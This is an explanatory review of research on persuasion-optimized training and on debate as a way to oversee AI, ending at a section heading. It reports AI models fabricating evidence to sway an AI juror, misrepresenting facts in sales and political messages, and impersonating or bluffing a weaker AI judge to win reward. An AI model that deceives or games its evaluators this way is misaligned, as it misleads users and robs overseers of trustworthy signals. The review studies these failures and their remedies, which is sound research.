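Raters usually try to pick the better answer, so training on their choices rewards a model for being right at least some of the time. Persuasion optimization instead rewards a model for how far it moves a judge's belief or choice, regardless of the truth. A developer might train a model this way for ordinary commercial reasons, such as selling products, negotiating prices or raising money for charity.

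Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, studied this kind of training with criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Each of 1,221 cases came with a fixed list of evidence. An AI prosecutor saw the list and argued for conviction over three rounds. An AI juror read the arguments and gave a probability of guilt after each round. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the prosecutor's reward was

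reward = juror's final belief in guilt − juror's starting belief

The fixed list made invented facts easier to identify, because any specific fact not on it counted as fabricated. The prosecutors were Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the juror was a larger Qwen model. A neutral juror started at 50%, while a stubborn one started at 10% and was told to demand overwhelming evidence. Wei and colleagues trained the prosecutors for 100 steps on 1,121 cases and tested them on the remaining 100 cases.

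With the stubborn juror, training raised the average change in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. The smaller model left the juror about 59% sure of guilt on average before training and about 96% sure afterward. For the average to be that high, the juror can have ended at 50% or below in at most about 8% of cases, even if certain of guilt in all the others. The trained prosecutor therefore won nearly every case, although the evidence was stronger in some than in others.

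Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. In a trial over a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, the trained model told the juror about a handwritten note and "a public-house surveillance video". Neither was on the list, and the court's records end in 1913, before video surveillance existed. By the end of training, 73% of games against the neutral juror contained false information, compared with nearly all games against the stubborn one. Real evidence probably brought the model less reward with the stubborn juror, so it had more to gain by inventing evidence.

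The habit carried over to persuading a buyer to view a house and giving nutrition advice, two tasks outside the training. The larger model's fabricated claims more than doubled in these tasks.

The set-up rewarded the prosecutor for fabricating evidence. The juror could not see the list of evidence and was told that anything the prosecutor revealed from it was true. There was no defence lawyer to object. The prosecutor was told to be honest, but its reward did not depend on honesty.

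### Which strategies moved the juror

Wei and colleagues sorted persuasion strategies into 31 acceptable and 11 unacceptable ones. The unacceptable ones either distort the facts, such as fabrication, or coerce the juror, such as threats. They then analysed 8,800 games that the Qwen models played under various prompts, and measured how strongly each strategy correlated with a higher final belief in guilt. They adjusted for the case, the model and the type of prompt, since some cases are easier to win.

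The strategies most strongly associated with success included misrepresenting real evidence, inventing evidence and "belief coercion", as well as some honest ones, such as appeals to logic. The reward did not distinguish honest strategies from dishonest ones, and training increased the use of the dishonest ones that worked. These are associations, so they don't prove that the inventions themselves persuaded the juror. Belief coercion, despite its name, means telling the juror what probability or verdict to reach, which human prosecutors routinely do in closing speeches.

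### Lying or failing to notice

A model that invents evidence may know that its claim is unsupported, or it may have lost track of what was on the evidence list. To find out which, Wei and colleagues collected fabricated claims from the start, middle and end of training and asked the models whether each was true of the case. In one version of the question, the model saw only the case and the evidence. In the other, it was again the prosecutor in the middle of the trial, and the court required a truthful answer.

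The results point to both explanations. When asked, the models recognized many of their own fabricated claims, and those from late in training were easier to recognize than the early ones. But the more training a model had received, the more often it accepted the same fabricated claims as true. Models also made more mistakes when put back in the prosecutor's role. The test contained only fabricated claims, so a model that had just become more inclined to answer "true" would also have done worse.

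Wei and colleagues gave the models extra training in telling real evidence from invented evidence until their accuracy was almost perfect, but the number of dishonest strategies per game hardly changed. A model can recognize a claim as false and still make it when the claim earns a reward.

### Penalties and good examples

Telling the models which strategies were forbidden helped at first, and so did fine-tuning them on honest arguments. Both effects faded as training on the juror's belief went on. Some models listed the forbidden strategies in their reasoning and then used them anyway.

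Changing the reward worked better:

reward = change in belief − 0.3 × number of dishonest strategies used

Under this rule, a dishonest strategy increases the reward only if it moves the juror's belief by more than 0.3. The best results came from combining the penalty with the list of forbidden strategies and 614 honest arguments written by GPT-5.4-mini. Over 200 steps, this combination reduced dishonest strategies by 72% for the smaller model and 61% for the larger one, while the change in belief still grew by 31% and 49%, respectively. Without the honest arguments, the penalty and the list reduced dishonest strategies by about 56%, and the change in belief grew by about 27%.

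Most of the improvement came from a drop in coercion, and distortion of the facts was harder to reduce. One reason may be that the penalty counts kinds of strategy rather than individual lies. A prosecutor that has already invented a witness gets no further penalty for inventing a document.

The same Qwen model played the juror, decided when to apply the penalty and measured the results, so a prosecutor might have learned to make dishonest claims that Qwen would miss. People who reviewed Qwen's verdicts on 30 games agreed with 95% of them. Those games included some from models trained with the penalty for 100 steps, but none from models trained for 200.

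### Sales, elections and social media

Similar training produced smaller and less consistent effects in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025). The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles, with instructions to stay faithful to the source. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played all 20, each with a different short biography.

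El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the message that most of the audience chose. Text feedback does the same, but also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought of the messages. Both methods increased success on average, and text feedback did slightly better. The table shows the text feedback results for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, where a win rate of 50% would mean an even contest.

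| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Problem measured | Before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Unsupported numbers | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Unsupported numbers | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Unsupported numbers | 1.7% → 4.8% |
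| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Unsupported numbers | 7.8% → 5.5% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. In a post about a bombing in Quetta, it changed "at least 78" deaths to 80. Populist language in campaign statements rose from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts rose by less than half a percentage point.

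These increases are less dramatic than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. Llama's posts became more accurate by the same measure. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that increased sales by 6.3 points raised misrepresentation from 2.28% to 2.41% of pitches. The paper counts any number that is not in the source as disinformation, so the measure misses false claims without numbers and includes true numbers from elsewhere.

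El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populism increased again, but unsupported numbers in campaign statements did not increase on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The choice of audience therefore affected what the models learned.

The researchers also showed real people pairs of product descriptions, one written by the Llama model before training and one after. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The paper's significance test assumes that these choices are independent, but they are not fully so, because they came from only 38 people. The experiment also does not show whether people would have noticed the false claims, because they could not see the original product information.

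### Persuasion that did not reduce accuracy

A third study seems to point the other way. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) had two copies of a Qwen model debate questions about a story. Both copies had read the story and argued for opposite answers, and a third copy that had not read it chose between them.

Reedi and colleagues changed the debaters' instructions without retraining the model. They started with 35 short instructions, in families such as logic, emotional appeal and deception, and held tournaments between them. In each round, they dropped the less successful half, and a language model wrote new instructions inspired by the remaining ones. After 20 rounds, they kept the 15 best. They ran this process twice, once scoring each instruction on whether it won debates, and once scoring pairs of instructions on whether the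 judge reached the right answer.

The generalization gap is the difference between the judge's accuracy on the questions used in the tournaments and its accuracy on new ones. It was smaller for instructions selected for persuasion than for those selected for accuracy in 10 of 12 combinations of model size and number of questions. The largest advantage was 13.94 percentage points, for the smallest model with only three questions. The judge's accuracy was 11.67 points lower on new questions when that model's instructions were selected for accuracy, but 2.27 points higher when they were selected for persuasion. With 100 questions, the advantage for the same model was only 0.59 points.

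A small gap is weaker evidence than it seems. Choosing instructions by their accuracy on three questions risks the winner's curse that Hu and Tang found with short tests. Choosing them by their persuasiveness never uses the right answers, so it cannot favour instructions that happened to produce them. Even instructions chosen at random would have an average gap of about zero if the new questions were equally difficult.

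Accuracy on new questions is more informative. Reedi and colleagues report that the persuasive instructions often matched or beat the others on this measure, and that in one setting the instructions that won more debates also led the judge to the right answer more often. The correlation was 0.89, but the calculation included a family of deliberately inept instructions, which probably made the correlation stronger.

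The study did not measure honesty. The starting instructions for the deception family included "You lie" and "You invent data", and in one run this family overtook the logical one in the last two rounds. The researchers advise against optimizing for persuasion alone, because it can reward deception.

### When the judges are people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a study of 76,977 people in Britain, is the closest human counterpart to these experiments. Participants rated their agreement with a political position before and after talking to one of 19 language models, which had been assigned to persuade them of it. An AI fact-checker with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from these conversations. On a sample of the claims, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

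The researchers used 56,283 of the conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change a person's mind. They then used it to pick each of the language model's replies from at least 12 candidates (best-of-N). For two open Llama models, this increased the persuasive effect by 2.32 points on a 100-point scale and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. For models that companies had already trained extensively, the persuasive gain was only 0.63 points.

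Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. When told to rely on information, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. People therefore received roughly twice as many accurate claims and more than four times as many inaccurate ones.

The models' persuasiveness did not seem to come from false claims. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. The falsehoods may have been a by-product of making so many claims.

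In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues and could win cash prizes. The advantage over coached debaters disappeared when the AI had to write short messages at human speed, which reduced its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

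Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims they made predicted their success better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

Neither study of political persuasion shows whether people would have resisted the same speaker arguing for something false, since political positions are rarely just true or false. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used questions with right answers, mostly about physics and probability. In their first experiment, 123 students each discussed five questions with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer. After each conversation, the students learned whether they had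 been right.

For the fifth question, the researchers picked one the student felt unsure about, and the model always argued against the student's answer. It persuaded the student 82% of the time when its own answer was false and 76% when it was true, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even when the model had been wrong in all four earlier conversations, students accepted its answer 61% of the time. Because students approved wrong answers about as often as right ones, training on their verdicts would not have rewarded accuracy.

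The feedback made people more careful. Across the paper's experiments, people who received it followed consistently helpful advisers 67% of the time and consistently unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, people followed the helpful advisers 38% of the time and the unhelpful ones 48%. True answers had an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own. Outside the laboratory, people often ask for advice on questions whose true answers they will learn late or never.

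Effects on political opinions may also be much weaker in everyday life. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A field experiment also found little effect (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). The evidence from people is also narrow. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that most earlier studies covered public policy and used American or British participants.

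### Why the results differ

Four of these studies optimized AI systems for persuasion, but their designs had little else in common:

| Study | Judge | Could the judge check claims? | Did an opponent reply? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | AI model | No, and it was told that the evidence was true | No | Many more fabrications |
| El and Zou | AI model | No | No, but there was a rival message | More misrepresentation in sales, mixed results elsewhere |
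| Reedi and colleagues | AI model | No | Yes | Often equal or better accuracy on new questions |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | People | Only from what they knew | No, but the listener could | Slightly fewer accurate claims |

The judge's inability to check claims cannot explain the split by itself, because the judge in Reedi and colleagues' debates had not read the story either. But that judge heard from an opponent who had read it and could point out an invented detail. The prosecutor at the Old Bailey did not risk being exposed in this way. Whether an opponent reliably protects a weak judge is a separate question.

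The debaters also had to argue both sides. With each instruction, they argued for the right answer in half of the debates and for the wrong one in the other half, so an instruction could earn points by helping them explain good evidence. The prosecutor always had to argue for guilt, and in a weak case the evidence limited how persuasive an honest argument could be.

The studies also differ in what they measured. Wei and colleagues counted dishonest arguments, while Reedi and colleagues counted correct verdicts. Both can increase at once, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. If two debaters exaggerate equally, the one with the right answer may still win more often, because the story contains better material for its case.

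The juror's instructions may explain why inventing evidence was associated with success at the Old Bailey but gave no clear advantage with people. A juror who has been told that all the evidence is true has no reason to doubt a surveillance video. Participants in the political study had no such assurance and could compare the model's claims with what they already knew. The strength of training may matter too. Wei and colleagues changed the model over 100 steps of reinforcement learning, whereas the human study mostly relied on choosing among replies from an existing model.

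Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one feature at a time and repeating the training. They could give the Old Bailey juror the list of evidence, remove the assurance that it was true, or add a defence lawyer. None of the four studies made these comparisons.

### A weakness most judges share

Most of these experiments reveal more about weaknesses that judges share than about inconsistency. Wei and colleagues trained each prosecutor against a single AI juror with one set of instructions. When they tested their models on a stubborn juror played by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the safeguards' relative performance was much the same, which suggests that the models had not merely learned one juror's quirks. El and Zou's 20 audience members had different biographies, but the same model played them all, and training followed the majority's preference.

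Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested tailoring by giving models a participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also details such as age, gender and party. This made the models only 0.43 points more persuasive on average, and no method of personalization added more than 1 point. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points. In a single conversation about British politics, then, an advocate gained more from a technique that worked on most people than from information about the judge. Williams and colleagues had found much stronger tailoring, but their simulated users were designed to reward opposite replies.

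## Whether an opposing advocate protects a weak judge

A defence lawyer with the evidence list could have told the Old Bailey juror that it included no surveillance video. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a similar way to supervise AI, called debate. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who may know much less than either picks the winner. Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, whether or not it is correct.

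The case for debate is that a false claim should be easier to expose than to defend. Its defender has to keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. A judge who can't find the mistake in a long proof may still be able to check a single step when someone points to it. If so, training debaters to win should also train them to make true claims.

### What debate needs from the opponent and the judge

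The opponent has to find the flaw, and the judge has to recognize it as one. The opponent's false objections must also fail most of the time. In the earlier formula for approval, a judge approves right answers at a rate a and wrong answers at a rate f, and accuracy pays only if a is well above f. Adding an opponent changes both rates:

new f = f × (1 − d × r)

new a = a × (1 − s)

Here d is the chance that the opponent finds the flaw in a wrong answer, r is the chance that the judge then accepts the objection, and s is the chance that a false objection leads the judge to reject a right answer they would otherwise have approved.

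The earlier judge approves 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, a gap of 40 points. With an opponent, if d is 0.75, r is 0.8 and s is 0.1, the judge approves 72% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones, and the gap grows to 56 points. If the judge is worse at telling good objections from bad ones, so that r and s are both 0.3, the rates are 56% and 31%. The gap is then only 25 points, so the judge would do better without an opponent.

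Theorists have tried to design rules under which honest debaters provably win. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes progress on the problem of obfuscated arguments, which are persuasive but very hard for a judge to evaluate. An opponent may know that such an argument is wrong but be unable to show the judge where the error is.

### Early experiments

The first results were discouraging. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested debates of one or two turns about long stories, using human debaters and judges, and found no significant improvement in accuracy. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues, which found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were GPT-4 models.

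*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) gave the idea its strongest early support. The debaters could read a story that the judges could not. Making the debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate, while making a lone consultant more persuasive made them less accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported a similar benefit from training debaters.

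But in these experiments, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) also tested tasks without that advantage, and on those tasks debate did not consistently beat the judge answering alone. Some of the benefit therefore came from debaters quoting the story to a judge who hadn't read it.

### People who already hold a view

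A judge with strong opinions is a harder test than one who lacks information. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 Americans with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. Both groups judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. In debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued over three rounds and the judge could question either. In consultancy, one copy argued for a side chosen at random. The AI advocates could cite web sources, including misinformation, that the judges could not open.

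| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Each method had 448 sessions. The 4.7-point difference in final accuracy among sceptics could be due to chance, while the 15.2-point difference among mainstream judges is much harder to explain that way.

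In the paper's consultancy sessions, where a lone advocate addressed the judge, judges ended up agreeing with the consultant 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 63% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. This 21-point advantage for the truth was slightly smaller than the 23 points by which judges had favoured the truth before hearing any arguments. In debate, the true side's lead over the false one grew from 26 points to 40. An advocate rewarded on these verdicts would have roughly twice as much reason to prefer the truth in debate as in consultancy.

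The comparison is flawed because the debates came after the consultancies, so the judges had already had practice. The researchers also invited back only 51 of the 68 judges, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges' accuracy before the debates was only about 2 points higher than in the consultancies, but they may have been better at using what they heard.

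*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by giving each person only one session. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and the advocates were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy went from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. Because the debate group happened to start much lower, it had more mistakes to correct, so the final difference of about 9 points between the groups is a fairer measure than the debate group's 16-point gain.

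The same debates did much less for AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Many of the AI judges already knew the answers, so debaters could tell them little that was new but could still talk them out of what they knew.

### When a critic helps an AI judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the judge see everything. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In consultancy, the solver defended its answer alone. In debate, the solver's model also played a critic, which read the answer and could agree or disagree with it.

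The table gives the improvement over consultancy in macro-F1, which counts correct and incorrect answers equally so that a judge can't score well by approving everything. The last column shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the answer themselves rather than repeating what an advocate told them.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Gain from the critic | Judge checked: without critic → with critic |
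|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the criticism as something to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less often once it had criticism to summarize. The drop was steep for gpt-oss-20B and smaller for Qwen3-4B, which still checked about half the time. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so these results don't show which matters more. The first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions.

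A false objection could badly mislead a judge that summarizes instead of checking. Here the critics mostly erred by failing to object to wrong answers, but nobody had trained them to win, and critics trained to win might raise more false objections. Further rounds of argument between solver and critic made no measurable difference, so one criticism was enough for grading existing answers.

### Training against an opponent

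Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to win votes from a weaker judge, Flash Lite, on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge stayed the same throughout training. In the simplest version, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the model wrote a solution and its reward was the share of eight judge votes in its favour. In debate, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was the share of votes against the solution. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver got 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure results.

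Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge. It wrote comments into its solutions as if it were the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, these tricks did not become dominant, and accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an automatic check of the answer supplied the reward. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the AI judge alone and the answer check. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, which may have delayed some of the exploitation, but slower training alone would not obviously raise the peak.

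The model learned to exploit the judge even faster when the judge saw two solutions side by side, as raters usually do in RLHF, than when the judge saw only one. The judge could compare the two solutions, but neither shows what is wrong with the other.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit criticisms to 50, 100 or 150 words, and they think debate training leads to exploitation of the judge by default without some such restriction. However, a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain.

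### Bold type, capitals and accusations

To see how much protection another turn gives, the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. They then compared three formats:

| Format | What the advocates learned with the weakened judge | Effect on the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Solution only | To impersonate the judge and declare it convinced | Superficial verdicts that echoed the solution |
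| Solution and criticism | The critic invented quotations, claimed falsely that the solver had misread the problem, and used bold type and capitals | Better verdicts than with no critic, though the critic's bluffs often swayed it |
| Solution, criticism and rebuttal | The solver answered with bold type, capitals and accusations against the critic | The best verdicts of the three, with more attention to the mathematics |

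Three turns with the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as two turns with the normal one. With the normal judge, early runs showed no benefit from a third turn. Elasky and colleagues similarly found that rebuttals added little for judges that could check a criticism themselves. A rebuttal seems most useful when the judge would otherwise believe a bluff.

Both sides' rhetoric escalated even though the judge's verdicts improved. The critic's standard instructions told it to confirm correct solutions and described misleading the judge as a failure. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because conceding earned it less reward.

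In a separate test, the researchers rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whichever side that favoured, and it improved only slowly. It learned well when they rewarded it for classifying solutions itself. The model could therefore learn to tell when a solution was wrong, but had much more trouble convincing this judge.

### Does the truth have an advantage?

If lying is harder than refuting a lie, debaters should do better when they argue for what they believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this with 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They first asked four models each question several times in different words and kept only the questions on which every model's answer stayed the same. All four models then won more often when they defended their earlier answer.

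This is weaker support for debate than it appears. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time regardless of who argued for it, so its own opinions clearly mattered a great deal. If it shared the debaters' opinions, as models with similar training may, a debater arguing for its own belief was also arguing for the judge's. The questions had no right answers, so the study cannot show whether the advantage came from sincerity or from agreeing with the judge. When a second AI judge compared single arguments without seeing the debate, it preferred those that went against the writer's beliefs and rated them clearer and more relevant.

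In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) based debates on detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people read one debate and decided who was guilty. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's later speeches to use a rhetorical trick: anchoring on an early claim, a logical fallacy, needless jargon or extra length. The other side kept its original speeches.

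The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Liu and colleagues had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. The opponent's speeches stayed fixed, so the opponent could not point out the trick. Hearing both sides therefore did not cancel the effect of a one-sided trick, but an opponent who could respond might have protected the judge better.

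People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so the first speaker won about six verdicts in ten either way. There were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, and the first speaker may have had the better case in some of them. In the 2025 study, by contrast, Haiku favoured the second speaker when the debaters took turns.

Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side was biased. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Participants answered the question about bias after giving their verdict. Those who explained their decision by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for others who gave reasons. Attending to evidence may have made them more accurate, or careful readers may be more likely both to cite evidence and to judge correctly.

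### When both sides know the judge's tastes

An opponent supplies missing information, but it does not change what the judge likes. Suppose a judge's choice depends on the evidence and on how well each side suits the judge's taste:

log-odds that the truthful side wins = advantage in evidence + advantage in taste

If the truthful side has an evidence advantage of 0.85 and both sides' speeches suit the judge's taste equally well, the truthful side wins 70% of the time. If only the lying side learns that this judge likes short, confident speeches, and gains an advantage of 0.85 by giving them, the truthful side's chance falls to 50%. If both sides learn it, these gains cancel and the chance returns to 70%. Each side therefore has to tailor its speeches to the judge just to avoid falling behind.

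Rahman and colleagues found some evidence that the effects of tailoring arguments to a judge can cancel out when both debaters do it. They gave AI judges the age, politics and COVID beliefs of their human participants. Accuracy was 78.5% when both debaters could read the judge's profile and 77.3% when neither could. But the judges were GPT-4o role-playing these participants, and may be much easier to please than real people.

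For the effect of a judge's taste to cancel out, both sides must also be able to satisfy it equally well, as they can if the judge likes capital letters. A taste for precise figures and vivid details is more dangerous, because a liar can invent as many as the judge wants, while an honest debater has only those in the evidence. The opponent can expose the inventions, but with a limit of 100 words it has to choose which ones. A taste for quotations that the judge can verify favours the honest side.

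Debaters who can choose their positions may start tailoring their case to the judge before the first speech. Carro and colleagues (2025) described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the models' beliefs, then asked the models which side they wanted to defend. The models often switched to the side the judge would like, but rarely switched when they had no description of the judge. The judge still heard both sides, because the researchers assigned the other position to the opponent. Without that rule, both debaters might defend the judge's opinion.

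A judge who has to pick one of two debaters cannot approve both, so general leniency has no effect, as in RLHF comparisons. Leniency does matter when the judge decides whether a single answer is correct, but a good critic can reduce its effect. In Elasky and colleagues' study, the Qwen and Gemini judges tended to accept too many wrong answers by themselves, and Opus 4.5 tended to reject too many right ones. The critics reduced both kinds of error. Those judges' scores also ended up within 3 points of the critic's own, so they had come to depend on it, and judges who rely on the same critic will share its mistakes.

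### Differences between individual judges

Almost all these results are averages over judges, so we can learn little from them about what an advocate could gain by knowing or choosing its judge. If debate makes judges 70% accurate on average, each judge might be right 70% of the time, or half might be right 90% of the time and half 50%. In both cases, a lying debater wins 30% of the time before a randomly drawn judge. If it can choose its judge, it still wins 30% of the time in the first case but 50% in the second.

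None of these studies measured such differences among human judges. Liu and colleagues had each person judge one debate, as did Carro and colleagues (2026), so they could not separate a person's lasting tastes from the difficulty of the case or a passing mood. Rahman and colleagues were better able to do this, because their judges averaged almost nine debates each and their statistical model allows some people to be more accurate than others. However, they compared the two belief groups rather than individual judges.

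Those comparisons are weak evidence that debate may narrow the accuracy gap between sceptics and mainstream judges. Sceptics were about 8 points more accurate than mainstream judges after consultancy, but the groups were within about 2 points of each other after debate. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Even if the groups were equally accurate, they could be right about different claims, and an advocate could still exploit that.

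There is slightly more evidence about AI judges. In the 2024 study of persuasive debaters, win rates and accuracy differed between judge models for the same kind of debate. To find out what an advocate could learn about a human judge, researchers would need to show the same people many debates, repeat some of them, and vary each side's style separately from its evidence.

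## Random assignment, panels and better measurement of raters

An advocate exploits differences between judges by choosing its judge, learning which judge it faces, or trying again. Developers can block all three without making any judge more consistent.

Patent filings in Western Texas fell by about 71% once plaintiffs in Waco could no longer count on getting Judge Albright. A rating team can likewise keep an advocate from choosing its rater by drawing one at random for every item. With the three earlier judges, who approved 20%, 50% and 80% of cases, a random draw cuts the advocate's chance of approval from the 80% it would get with the most lenient judge to 50%. The outcome still depends on luck, because someone whose case goes to the strictest judge has only a 20% chance.

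Assigning raters at random doesn't prevent tailoring if the advocate learns who was drawn. It helps to hide the rater's identity, and to draw a new rater for each item because verdicts on the first items in a batch can reveal what a rater likes. Removing names may not be enough, since an advocate with access to raters' past comments could still recognize them. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a program could tell which of four people had labelled and commented on a pair of sentences. It was right 57% of the time when given one annotation and 96% of the time when given the average of 50 annotations by the same person, compared with 25% for guessing. Even if raters can't be identified, the advocate can still appeal to tastes that most of them share.

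Against repeated tries, a developer can limit submissions and have a fresh judge give the final score. How much this helps depends on whether the two judges make the same mistakes. In the earlier best-of-ten example, the winning score was 2.18 units above average, of which half was error. If the fresh judge's errors are as large and have a correlation of r with the first judge's, the expected lead on the second scoring is

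1.09 + r × 1.09

A fresh judge removes the whole illusory gain if the judges' errors are independent, but only half of it if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, in which case the lead is 1.63.

### What a panel is worth

A panel averages out differences in leniency, taste and mood, but only as far as its members err independently. Suppose n judges have errors with the same variance, σ², and any two judges' errors have a correlation of r. The variance of their average error is

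(1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The first term in the square brackets comes from each judge's own error, and the second from the errors that pairs of judges share. The average of m independent judges would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

This is the earlier formula for groups of raters, applied to a single group. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 9 / 3.4, or about 2.6, independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind can never raise that number above 1/r, which is about 3.3 here.

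The formula covers errors that vary from item to item, but removing a bias that all the judges share requires something else, such as a penalty like the one proposed for agreement or an opponent who can point out the mistake.

### AI judges make the same mistakes

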